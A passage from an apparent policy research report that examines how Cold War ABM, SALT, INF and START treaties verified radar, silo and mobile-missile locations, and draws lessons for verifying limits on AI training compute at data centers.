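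Soviet officials knew their position was weak. In an internal note from December 1986, the Soviet arms control official Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar did contradict Article VI because its antenna faced the country's interior.

### Greenland, England and the end of the dispute

Senior Soviet leaders objected in turn, in a November 1987 memo in the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, that the United States had put a large new phased-array radar into operation at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in England. Neither place is on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was only modernizing early-warning radars that had been at both sites since before the treaty.

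The Soviet complaint had some merit. Article VI applied only to radars deployed "in the future", so the original radars at Thule and Fylingdales were legal. But the treaty's clause on modernization and replacement covered ABM systems and their components, and did not mention early-warning radars, so it was debatable whether a much more capable radar on an old site counted as a new deployment. The Soviet case was still weaker than the American complaint about Krasnoyarsk, where there had been no earlier radar to replace.

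The memo mainly proposed trades. Both sides could mothball the disputed radars and drop their claims, or the Soviet Union could suspend work near Krasnoyarsk if the United States took similar steps in Britain. As a last resort, the Soviet Union would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that a Soviet official made a similar offer in public in 1988, without mentioning Thule or Fylingdales and while still denying any violation.

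The United States refused to trade. In FAS's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the American delegation demanded that the radar be dismantled and said that even a complete halt to construction would not be enough. The United States would not conclude any new strategic arms agreement until the radar was gone, and it threatened to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty.

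The Soviet Union stopped building the station in October 1988 and at first proposed turning it into a space research center. In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar, built inland for convenience and to save money, and that it would be dismantled. He repeated the admission to the Soviet parliament on October 23. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* quoted him as describing the station as "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" and calling it an open violation. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out.

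Dismantling began in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), almost seven years after the satellite found the radar. The station had never operated. The location rule gave the United States a clear violation to point to, but could not make the Soviet Union correct it. The Soviet Union did so only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a strategic arms treaty and could not get one while the radar stood.

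Russia later built a new early-warning radar in the same area, at Yeniseysk, which went on combat duty in December 2017. This was legal because the ABM Treaty was no longer in force.

### The American withdrawal

By the late 1990s the United States wanted to defend its whole territory against a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Article I forbade such a defense, no matter how few interceptors it used. According to NTI, the Clinton administration proposed amendments in January 2000 that would have allowed a site in Alaska and let existing early-warning radars help guide interceptors. The proposal kept the limit of 100 interceptors but would have changed where they could be placed and what they could defend.

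Russia wanted to keep the treaty, but the Bush administration decided to leave it. Article XV let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. President Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, and the treaty ended on June 13, 2002. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. A day after the treaty ended, Russia announced its withdrawal from START II, a 1993 treaty on deeper cuts in strategic weapons, and the Pentagon announced it would build interceptor silos in Alaska by 2004.

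The United States left the ABM Treaty because its location rules had worked as intended. The defended areas were drawn so that they could not grow into a national defense, so a party that wanted even a thin national defense had to change the treaty or abandon it. A treaty with only a numerical limit would have let the United States put up to 100 interceptors in Alaska.

### Keeping data centers from working as one

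The AI counterpart of the 1,300 km rule would stop a developer from joining several data center campuses into one training system. If an agreement capped the number of chips at each campus, a developer could connect five campuses just under the cap and train a model as large as the cap was meant to prevent, much as two adjacent ABM areas could have pooled their interceptors.

Distance alone would constrain data centers much less than it constrains missile defenses. An interceptor has a limited range and only minutes to reach a warhead, and a ground radar cannot detect targets far beyond the horizon. Data centers only have to exchange data, and light crosses 1,300 km of optical fiber in about 6.5 milliseconds, while one step of a large training run can take several seconds. The main obstacle to distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model, is the amount of data the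 sites must exchange. An owner can reduce this obstacle by adding fiber or by using a training method that requires less communication between sites.

A closer equivalent of the separation rule would therefore limit the capacity of the links between campuses. This would be harder to check than a radar's position, because satellites cannot measure how much data a buried cable carries. Inspectors would have to measure traffic where the cables enter each campus. Operators would also have lawful reasons to want fast links, such as backing up data and serving customers. An exemption for those uses would depend on purpose, as the exemption for space-tracking radars did. Inspectors might then have to decide whether a stream of encrypted data was a backup or part of a training run.

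## The freeze on missile silos in SALT I and SALT II

On May 26, 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. Under the five-year agreement, both countries could keep their existing silos but could not start building new ones.

### What each agreement froze

Article I of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both countries from starting construction of additional fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. An agreed statement let them finish launchers already "under active construction" when the agreement was signed. The text sets numerical limits for submarines and their missiles but not for ICBMs. *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office, treats the existing totals of 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers as the limits.

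Both countries could modernize what they had, but they could not convert launchers for light ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. They also agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions "significantly", which they took to mean an increase of more than 10 to 15 percent.

These limits were loosely worded. The Soviet delegation refused to define a heavy missile, so the Americans announced their own definition. It was also unclear whether a country could increase both a silo's depth and its diameter by 15 percent. Doing both would multiply the silo's volume by 1.15³, or about 1.52. SALT II settled this by capping the increase in volume at 32 percent, the increase from widening a silo 15 percent without deepening it (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

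Mobile missiles were a larger gap. The United States had wanted to ban mobile ICBM launchers, but it withdrew the proposal six days before the signing. It declared instead that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet Union did not endorse this statement, so it was not bound by it. In 1979 the State Department still believed that the Soviet Union had deployed no mobile ICBMs.

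Neither the Interim Agreement nor the statements attached to it mention moving a silo. Article I of the agreement arguably covered this, since moving a silo means digging a new one. But it banned only "additional" launchers, and Article IV allowed replacement, so a government could have argued that it was free to fill in one silo and dig another elsewhere. SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), explicitly banned relocation in its own Article IV, where each side "undertakes not to relocate fixed ICBM launchers." Like the rest of SALT II, this rule was never legally in force.

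### Why satellites were enough

Satellites had plenty of time to catch a new silo. In a July 1973 memo to Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, Odeen (1973), in *SALT Intelligence*, referred to an "18-24 month construction period" for new Soviet silos. Suppose that a satellite photographs a missile field once a month and that cloud spoils four pictures out of five. The chance of at least one clear picture in 18 months is

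1 − 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.98.

This assumes that each month's weather is independent, which is optimistic for a Siberian winter. It also assumes that the satellite is photographing the right place, but the radar near Krasnoyarsk went unnoticed for years. Silos were probably easier to find than that radar, because the natural places to build them were existing missile fields, which had the roads, cables and crews they need and which American satellites already watched closely.

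The Interim Agreement repeated the ABM Treaty's promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and not to conceal things deliberately. But it did not require either country to change its current construction practices, so a country that had always built under a roof could continue to.

### Two disputes about silos

The two countries took their complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had set up in December 1972. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner from each country, and its proceedings were private. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in its *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the privacy was useful because it let the two sides discuss an ambiguous activity before anyone outside called it a violation.

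In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union building silos of an unfamiliar design at several launch sites. If the silos were for ICBMs, they violated Article I. The Soviet Union said they were hardened launch control centers. Odeen's memo shows that officials asked whether anything could confirm the Soviet explanation early in construction, and whether the Soviet Union could alter the silos so that they could never launch missiles. The declassified version withholds the CIA's answers.

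The question stayed open for about four years. According to a State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted, the United States gradually concluded from further intelligence that the Soviet account was true, and it closed the matter in early 1977. A silo begun in 1973 would have been finished about two years earlier, so if the Soviet Union had been lying, it would have had working launchers well before the United States was sure.

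The second dispute was over the shelters that American crews used to keep the weather off Minuteman silos during construction. Since 1962, crews had used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet (28 or 65 square meters). In 1973, while modernizing and hardening the silos, they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square meters). Between four and twelve were up at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet Union called this deliberate concealment.

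The United States replied that the shelters were only for protection from the weather. Even if that was true, a satellite could not see what workers were doing underneath, and the exemption for current practices was a weak defense for shelters nearly four times as large as the old ones. Graybeal considered this the Soviet Union's only legitimate complaint. In early 1977, the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half. This did not satisfy the Soviet Union, and the United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. SALT II, signed the next month, banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification.

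The United States made a similar complaint in 1977, when the Soviet Union put a large net over a silo it was converting at a test range. American officials objected that the net could hide an increase in the silo's dimensions. The Soviet Union denied that the Interim Agreement applied but took the net down.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about what was inside the silos or what workers were doing to them, but neither disputed where the silos were. Satellites were much better at showing a silo's location than its contents or the work being done on it.

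### More warheads in the same silos

The freeze did not limit how many warheads a silo's missile could carry. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile send several warheads to different targets. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that by the mid-1970s the United States had finished deploying MIRVs on its Minuteman III missiles, and its ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads. That was more than two for each of its 1,054 launchers.

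The Soviet Union deployed its first missiles with MIRVs in 1974. Podvig lists the Soviet force year by year from the papers of Katayev, the Soviet arms control official. Multiplying the number of each type of missile by the warheads it carried gives these totals:

| Year | Soviet ICBMs, excluding older types | ICBMs with MIRVs | Warheads on ICBMs with MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,166 | 10 | 80 |
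| 1975 | 1,264 | 86 | 528 |
| 1976 | 1,416 | 204 | 1,268 |
| 1977 | 1,416 | 332 | 2,072 |
| 1978 | 1,416 | 426 | 2,648 |

The rise in missiles before 1976 probably came from silos returning to use after conversion and from others that the Soviet Union had been allowed to finish. From 1976 to 1978 the number of missiles did not change, while the number of warheads on missiles with MIRVs more than doubled. By 1979 the Soviet Union had refurbished more than 800 silos. American satellites could follow this work, and nearly all of it was legal.

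One of the new missiles, the SS-19, carried six warheads and was much bigger than the SS-11, the light missile it replaced. Under the definition of a heavy missile that the United States had announced in 1972, it was a heavy missile in a light missile's silo. But the Soviet Union had never accepted that definition, and the State Department conceded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. SALT II then defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the heaviest light missile already deployed, so the SS-19 still counted as light.

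The negotiators knew about MIRVs and chose not to limit them. The OSD Historical Office explains that the United States accepted a higher Soviet limit on launchers because it was ahead in warheads, accuracy and MIRV technology. Leaving MIRVs out preserved that lead for a few years. But the Soviet Union had more silos and larger missiles, so it had more to gain once it mastered the same technology.

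Americans soon worried that the Soviet Union could destroy their silos in a surprise attack. A common claim in the late 1970s was that it would shortly be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing only 210 of its own. With ten warheads each, those missiles would carry 2,100 warheads, or about two for every American launcher. If each missile had carried only one warhead, the same attack would have taken more missiles than the Soviet Union had silos, so the freeze would have ruled it out.

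Podvig shows from Soviet records that American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability attributed to it about a decade earlier. Fear of these missiles still helped justify new American ones, including the MX and the Trident II. The OSD Historical Office concludes that the SALT agreements made the arms race worse, because they allowed modernization and did not limit MIRV technology.

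SALT II tried to limit what was in the silos. Each country could have at most 820 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs, and no ICBM could carry more than ten warheads. That allowed up to 8,200 warheads on such missiles, far more than either country had in 1979. Some American projections had put the Soviet total as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s.

Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so SALT II counted launchers by type. If a country had ever tested a type of launcher with a missile carrying MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as holding one, except those used for tests and training. All ICBM launchers around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, also counted as holding missiles with MIRVs, whatever was in them. If either country later built or converted a silo, it had to be visible from the outside whether the silo was for missiles with MIRVs. These rules could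 overcount, but they allowed each country to check the limit by satellite.

### A data center that grows in place

Google's data center campus in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how a freeze on sites could fail in the same way. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts its current capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents, with 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. Compute would grow about 4.5 times while power grew about 1.7 times, because newer chips do more work per megawatt. The estimates by building show the change more clearly:

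| Building | Start of operation | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 | 401,000 | 5,100 |

The fifth building would have ten times the compute of the first for the same power. If the projections hold, compute per megawatt in new buildings is doubling about every 15 months.

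The comparison with MIRVs is inexact because the projected growth comes from two new buildings as well as better chips. A freeze on new sites would allow all of that growth. A freeze on new buildings would stop the fourth and fifth and keep the campus at 199,000 H100-equivalents, but only until Google replaced the chips in the first three. If Google refitted those three with the chips projected for the fifth, they would hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, six times today's total, without new buildings or more power. The refit might also require new cooling and wiring inside the buildings.

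Replacing the chips in a declared data center would be much harder to see than putting a new missile in an old silo. The Soviet Union had to rebuild silos in the open, while new chips arrive by truck and go in through a loading dock. SALT II counted a silo under conversion once the work definitely showed what the silo would become. Satellite images may never show a chip replacement that clearly. Inspectors would have to count chips inside the building or track them from the factory.

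A treaty could instead borrow SALT II's counting by type and treat every megawatt as if it powered the most efficient chips in use. At the third building's efficiency, Omaha's 237 megawatts would count as about 330,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds more than Epoch AI estimates are there. Owners of old chips would object, and the count would have to rise each time a more efficient chip appeared. Under a fixed ceiling, these owners might have to switch off machines because someone else had upgraded theirs. MIRI's draft agreement avoids this by limiting chips directly, but it requires letting inspectors in.

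### Deciding when a building has started

A freeze also needs a cutoff date and a test for what had begun by then. The Interim Agreement's dates were awkward even for silos. It banned new starts after July 1, 1972, but allowed the completion only of launchers under construction on May 26, so the status of any silo begun in the five weeks between was unclear. The two delegations had separately agreed to do nothing in the meantime that the agreement would prohibit.

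It would be harder to decide when construction started at Google's Omaha campus. Builders began clearing land there in November 2021, more than two years before the first building opened. By October 2025 they had cleared more land south of the third building. On May 15, 2026, the third building was almost complete and the ground for the fourth and fifth was still empty. Under a freeze that took effect that day, Google could have finished all five buildings if clearing land counted as a start, but only three if a start meant laying foundations. The fourth and fifth buildings would add about 705,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times what the campus has now.

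Foundations are a better test than cleared land for deciding where a company may build. Clearing a field is cheap, so if that were enough, companies that expected a treaty would clear far more land than they needed. Foundations cost more and are easy to date from photographs. But a company could still pour many of them before the deadline and finish the buildings years later. To prevent this kind of stockpiling, SALT II barred each country from having more weapons under construction than a normal building schedule required. A data center treaty could set a similar limit, or give builders a deadline for finishing whatever they had started.

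"Additional site" is also hard to define. The 1972 freeze applied to individual silos, so a country could not build another one inside an existing missile base. If a data center treaty counted campuses, a company could buy adjacent land, run fiber to it and call it part of the old site. If the treaty counted buildings, a company could enlarge an existing one. A limit on each campus's total power would close both loopholes, since any expansion needs electricity, but a company could still install better chips.

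## Deployment areas for mobile missiles in INF and START I

Satellites can locate missile silos, which lets a treaty partner count them but also lets an attacker target them. Putting missiles on vehicles and moving them around keeps an attacker from knowing where to aim, but it also makes the missiles harder for a treaty partner to find and count. The INF Treaty and START I handled this by requiring each side to disclose which region its mobile missiles were in, but not where in the region they were on a given day.

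### The MX shelter plan

The United States worked on the problem before any treaty required it to. The MX, short for Missile Experimental, was a new ICBM with ten warheads. On June 8, 1979, ten days before the signing of SALT II, the White House promised to base it in a way that was "both survivable and verifiable" (Granum 1979, *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision*). President Carter chose a basing design that September. In a film clip in Bill Moyers Journal's *The MX Debate*, he called it affordable and consistent with the country's SALT goals.

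Each of 200 missiles would have its own loop of road with 23 blast-resistant shelters, according to The New York Review of Books. The shelters would be at least 7,000 feet (2.1 km) apart, so that one warhead could not destroy two of them. Crews would move the missile around the loop, and an attacker would not know which shelter held it. The whole deployment area, planned for the deserts of Nevada and Utah, would have 4,600 shelters.

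To be sure of destroying all 200 missiles, the Soviet Union would have had to aim at least one warhead at each of the 4,600 shelters. Even if every Soviet warhead worked, it would have used 2.3 for each of the 2,000 American warheads destroyed. Against an MX in an ordinary silo, one Soviet warhead could destroy ten American ones.

Time reported that crews could pull back all the shelter roofs at once so that Soviet satellites could photograph and count the missiles. This would briefly reveal each missile's position. *Right Missile Track, Wrong Horse*, a press commentary from 1979, argued that knowing which shelter held a missile would do the Soviet Union little good, because the missile could move to another one in the minutes before a warhead arrived. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, thought some of the extra verification features were unnecessary, especially the view ports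 in the shelters, because it expected the main method of checking the treaty to prevent undetected extra missiles.

The Office of Technology Assessment was more worried. Its *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* (1981) considered what would happen if the Soviet Union built the same kind of shelter system. A country with such a system would already have the shelters, vehicles, crews and communications for a much larger force, and would need only more missiles. Under the American plan, 4,400 shelters would be empty at any time, and one extra missile per loop would double the force. The United States therefore had to design MX verification procedures that it would also trust for checking a Soviet system.

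The Soviet Union also argued that the shelters were new fixed launchers, which SALT II banned. The United States replied that a shelter could not launch anything until a vehicle brought in the missile, its launcher and the supporting equipment.

The plan's greatest weakness was that the Soviet Union could respond by building more warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the United States would have to keep building shelters until they outnumbered the Soviet warheads that threatened them. The cost was therefore uncertain. The 1979 commentary put it at $33 billion, and two years later Time put it at $40 billion. GAO warned Congress that it was impossible to predict the eventual cost, the number of shelters or the size of the deployment area.

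President Reagan canceled the plan on October 2, 1981. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1981), he argued that however many shelters the United States built, "the Soviets can build more missiles, more quickly, and just as cheaply." The arithmetic supports him, since 460 missiles with ten warheads each could cover all 4,600 shelters. A treaty limit on warheads could have helped, but SALT II allowed 8,200 on ICBMs with MIRVs, enough to hit every shelter with 3,600 left over.

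Reagan put the MX in existing silos, even though the shelters had been proposed because those silos were vulnerable. The United States had planned to base 200 missiles in a way that could survive an attack, but it deployed 50 in silos, according to Zwart (2012).

### Deployment areas in the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's location rules had to work for only three years, because both countries were to destroy all the missiles the treaty covered within that time. Until then, an inspector or satellite analyst had to be able to distinguish a missile awaiting destruction from one a country was trying to keep.

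Article VIII of the treaty, as reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), allowed intermediate-range missiles and their launchers only in deployment areas, at support facilities such as repair shops or storage depots, or in transit between these locations. A deployment area was a region containing one or more missile bases, within which the missiles could operate. The two countries listed all these areas when they signed, and neither could add an area or change the boundaries of an existing one. From July 1, 1988, a month after the treaty took effect, the missiles could no longer be at factories or test ranges.

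A transit could last at most 25 days. The owner had to report it within 48 hours of the missile's arrival, giving the route's end points and times, the means of transport, and the missile's location at least once every four days along the way. An analyst who photographed a Soviet SS-20 missile on the road might have had to wait up to 27 days from its departure to learn whether the trip was declared. This delay mattered less for the many trips to places where missiles would be destroyed, because the owner had to announce each round of destruction at least 30 days ahead and identify the places the missiles would come from.

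The INF Treaty banned concealment that impeded verification, except when it was part of normal training, maintenance and operations inside deployment areas. Crews could keep using camouflage there, so the other side could know which deployment area a missile was in without being able to target it.

One clause of the INF Treaty covered road-mobile ICBMs, which the treaty did not ban. For up to three years, either side could ask the other to display the launchers at one of its bases for these missiles. Within six hours, the owner had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters and drive the launchers fully out, then leave them in the open until twelve hours after the request. Each side could make six requests a year. The clause probably existed because an ICBM base would have been a good place to hide a banned SS-20. In practice it bound only the Soviet Union, which had begun deploying the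 road-mobile SS-25 in the mid-1980s, because the United States had no road-mobile ICBMs.

### The areas in START I

START I allowed mobile ICBMs indefinitely. The United States had first proposed banning them because it could not locate or target them in a war and doubted that it could count them, but the Soviet Union refused. The treaty instead limited each side to 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs, and Article VI set detailed rules for where the launchers could be.

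The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* gives different rules for trucks and trains:

| Rule | Road-mobile launchers | Rail-mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Restricted area of at most 5 square km | Rail garrison, with no track more than 20 km from an exit |
| Capacity | At most ten launchers in each restricted area | At most seven garrisons per country, with five parking sites each |
| Room for routine movement | Deployment area of at most 125,000 square km | No bounded area, but at most half the launchers out at once |
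| Relocating at one time | 15 percent of launchers or five, whichever is greater | 20 percent of launchers or five, whichever is greater |
| Time allowed for relocation | 25 days | 25 days |

Road-mobile launchers were based in small restricted areas within larger deployment areas. Each deployment area could contain only one ICBM base, which consisted of one or more restricted areas and a maintenance facility. Deployment areas could not overlap one another, and neither could restricted areas. A restricted area could hold only one type of missile, and its sheds could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared there. An extra launcher would therefore have had to stand outdoors or take the place of a declared one.

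START I set no deployment areas for trains carrying missiles, presumably because the rail network already confined them. Instead, it made their garrisons easy to watch. Each garrison could have at most two entrances, with at most two sets of tracks through each, and each shed could hold only one train. All trains carrying a given type of missile had to have the same standard arrangement of railcars, with exceptions for trains on the move. A country could have at most seven garrisons with five parking sites each, which limited it to 35 trains.

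The treaty also kept spare missiles away from the launchers that could fire them. Storage facilities for a type of missile had to be at least 100 km from any deployment area for that type. A base's maintenance facility could hold two spares of each type, and a deployment area could have at most two of the vehicles that loaded missiles onto launchers in the field. The treaty also prohibited reloading a mobile launcher in less than four hours.

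### One base over a year

Suppose that a country has 300 road-mobile launchers. One of its bases has 36 of them, nine in each of four restricted areas.

In March, three launchers leave for a week of training in the surrounding forest. This is a routine movement, which must begin and end at the same restricted area under the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*. Article VI sets no limit on how many road-mobile launchers can do this at once or how long they can stay out. The crews may also hide under camouflage, because START I, like the INF Treaty, allowed concealment in deployment areas. The other side's satellites may photograph the convoy on a road or miss it. A photograph of one launcher is evidence of a breach only if the launcher is outside the deployment area, and even then it might be relocating or taking part in an announced crisis dispersal.

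In June, five launchers move permanently to a base 1,500 km away. They may leave the deployment area but must arrive within 25 days. Up to 15 percent of the country's 300 launchers, or 45, may be relocating at the same time. The other side receives notice of the move and can compare it with any sightings along the way. The new base also needs room, because each restricted area can hold only ten launchers.

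In September, the other side requests a display. Article XII allows seven requests a year across road-mobile launchers, rail-mobile launchers and bombers, with no more than two at any one base. Each request can cover restricted areas holding at most 10 percent of the country's road-mobile launchers. Here that is 30 launchers, so the other side can choose three of the base's four areas. Within 12 hours of the request, the owner must open the shed roofs and move the launchers next to the sheds or halfway out of them. The roofs must stay open and the launchers must stay in place until 18 hours after the request. If the request comes at 8 p.m., the launchers must be on display from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. the next day. The requesting side can time this for daylight and a satellite pass, but clouds could still block the view.

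The display shows only the launchers at the base. If three of the 27 are out training, satellites should see 24. The owner also has 12 hours to drive an illegal launcher into the forest, although the drive might reveal it. A display is therefore good evidence that a base does not house large numbers of extra launchers, but it is poor evidence about launchers hidden elsewhere.

The base might also take part in an exercise dispersal, in which launchers left their restricted areas together to practice for war. Under Article XIII, an exercise could last up to 30 days, and a country could hold no more than two exercises in any two calendar years. Road-mobile launchers had to stay within their deployment areas. The other side could not request displays or make the usual inspections at the bases involved until the exercise ended. Inspectors could then check that the launchers present and those still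 away did not exceed the declared number.

In November the country announces an operational dispersal under Article XIV in response to a crisis. All 300 launchers can leave their deployment areas and stay out as long as the government thinks necessary. The country can suspend inspections, displays and nearly all treaty notices, but it must still announce missile test flights. The dispersal also covers its bombers and missile submarines.

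The other side receives a notice of when the dispersal began, and then has to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence. Article XIV does not suspend the ban on interfering with those satellites. But even clear satellite images would not show why the launchers had left. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that a mass takeoff of aircraft carrying MX missiles, intended to protect the missiles, could look to the Soviet Union like preparation for an attack. Columns of launchers leaving every base could give the same impression.

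Suppose the dispersal ends on December 1. By then the launchers must be back in their deployment areas or on their way to new bases, but they need not be in their sheds. Notices resume by December 4, and the other side can inspect and request displays again from December 5. For 30 days after the dispersal, it can also make two display requests beyond the annual seven. If it uses both for road-mobile launchers, it can see at most 60 of the 300. It would have to check the rest through ordinary requests and inspections, which would take much longer.

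### How the large areas protected missiles

A launcher in its shed was an easy target. A restricted area of 5 square km could be a circle with a radius of 1.3 km, and one warhead might destroy everything in it. Four warheads might destroy the base in the example, with its 36 launchers.

The deployment area could be 25,000 times as large. A circle of 125,000 square km has a radius of about 200 km and covers nearly as much land as England. Suppose that a warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km, an area of about 79 square km. Suppose also that launchers can travel at 40 km per hour in any direction from the base. If the attacker knows only when they left, the area it has to cover grows with the square of the time:

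| Time since leaving | Greatest distance from base (km) | Area to cover (square km) | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 310 | 4 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 5,000 | 64 |
| 2 hours | 80 | 20,000 | 256 |
| 5 hours | 200 | 126,000 | 1,600 |

The true numbers of warheads needed would be higher, since circles cannot cover an area without overlapping. Few governments would use 1,600 warheads on one deployment area to destroy 36, and covering about three areas would have used up all 4,900 ballistic missile warheads that START I allowed each side.

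A heavy launcher cannot go everywhere, so roads, lakes and swamps would reduce the area to search. Better surveillance would reduce it much more. If a satellite had photographed a launcher an hour earlier, the attacker would need 64 warheads for it instead of 1,600. The Office of Technology Assessment had described the same problem for MX missiles on ships: keeping the ships in a limited area would make them easier to count but would also let the Soviet Union concentrate its search there.

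The parties to START I made the deployment areas large enough for the missiles to survive, and accepted that the other side would learn little about launchers in the field. Survival still depended on moving the launchers out of their sheds before an attack, so operational dispersal was very important to the country that had them. A right to inspect the bases during a crisis would have put foreign officials there just as crews were moving the launchers into hiding.

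### What New START left out

By 2010 only Russia had mobile ICBMs, so the restrictions on them affected only Russia, which wanted fewer restrictions. The United States had also come to agree that mobile missiles made Russia's forces more likely to survive an attack and so made the nuclear balance more stable.

New START kept the rule that deployed mobile launchers had to be based at ICBM bases, but dropped many of START I's more detailed provisions. It set no separate limit on warheads on mobile missiles and no limit on spare missiles. American monitors also lost their permanent post outside the Russian missile assembly plant at Votkinsk. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory.

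Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, thought these changes left large gaps. In *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* (2010), he argued that Russia could build any number of spare missiles and send them into the field behind its mobile launchers, which could reload after firing. He also noted that the treaty defined a mobile launcher as one on a "self-propelled" vehicle. A railcar needs a locomotive, so Russia might be able to build missile trains outside the limits.

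Ford was right that New START did not limit the number of spare missiles, but it did restrict where they could be. They had to stay at listed facilities and could not enter deployment areas, so sending a spare into the field with a launcher would have been a violation. That rule could not have stopped Russia from reloading during a nuclear war, but it would have made the necessary rehearsals risky. Defenders of the treaty added that Russia had not practiced reloading in the field. They also considered a hidden stockpile unlikely, because Russia was building fewer than ten missiles a year and the United States had spent 15 years counting Russia's mobile missiles under START I.

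The Obama administration answered the point about trains by citing the treaty's general definition of an ICBM launcher, which covered any device intended to contain and launch an ICBM. This was the better reading, since the definition did not depend on how the device moved. Russia had also already retired its missile trains, and closed their last base in 2007. Still, a definition that mentioned railcars would have avoided the argument.

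### Suspending inspections at a data center

START I allowed large deployment areas because both sides had come to accept that mobile missiles should be hard to destroy. A country that could retaliate after an attack had less reason to strike first. This reasoning does not apply to data centers, because MAIM depends on rivals being able to find and disable each other's AI projects. An AI treaty could therefore require the exact location of every large data center without defeating its purpose, except where computing moves between sites.

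A government might nevertheless want a right like the one in Article XIV to send foreign inspectors home during a crisis. That right would be much more dangerous for computing than it was for missiles, because a data center could start a forbidden training run as soon as the inspectors left, on chips it already had. A country could add illegal launchers only as fast as it could build them or bring them out of hiding.

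At half their rated speed, the 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could perform about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations per second, and would reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement in

10²⁴ ÷ (1.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 900 seconds,

or 15 minutes. START I's inspections resumed four days after a dispersal ended. In four days, the same site could perform 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, about 380 times the ceiling.

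A safer clause would let a state exclude inspectors only if it also shut down the chips they were monitoring. Satellites could roughly verify the shutdown, because a large data center gives off much less heat when its chips are idle. But a government that relied on the site for its defense would be least willing to switch it off in a crisis.

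## Declaring facilities and reporting changes

Inspectors learn little from walking through a missile depot unless they have a list to compare it with. START I required each side to give the other a list of its weapons and their locations, keep it up to date, and let inspectors check it. Facilities remained subject to inspection even after they closed. The steps are easiest to follow through an example, an imaginary Russian depot that stores spare missiles for road-mobile launchers.

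### The entry and the site diagram

The first list gave data as of September 1, 1990. Each side handed over diagrams of its facilities within 30 days of signing the treaty in July 1991. When the treaty took effect on December 5, 1994, the parties had 30 days to update every figure.

The depot's entry would give its name, its function, the number of missiles of each type and its coordinates. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex J* requires latitude and longitude only to the nearest minute. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 km, so the depot could be almost a kilometer north or south of the stated point. If two places of the same type or appearance were within a minute of each other, the owner had to give seconds as well. Each missile for a mobile launcher also had a unique identifier, and the owner had to report its location.

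The site diagram was more precise. It was drawn to scale and showed the boundary, the road and rail entrances, and every building intended for missiles and large enough to hold them, unless its doors were too small for a missile to pass through. For underground structures, it showed the outline and the entrances.

Inspectors could not search beyond the boundary, so an owner might have wanted to redraw it to keep them out of a particular building. To do so, the owner had to explain what would happen to the building, and the other side had to agree to the new boundary and to any inspection of the part being dropped. The two sides settled such matters in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START I's equivalent of the commission that had handled the silo disputes of the 1970s.

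Neither side could publish the other's coordinates or diagrams without permission, although both could release the 1990 figures.

### The first inspection

Baseline inspections tested the opening entries. *START I*, an article-by-article legal analysis, gives the original period for them as 45 to 165 days after the treaty took effect. The parties later moved this to 85 to 205 days, or roughly March through June 1995. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities Relating to the Treaty* sets this timetable for a site such as the depot:

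| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Notice that a team is coming | At least 16 hours before it lands |
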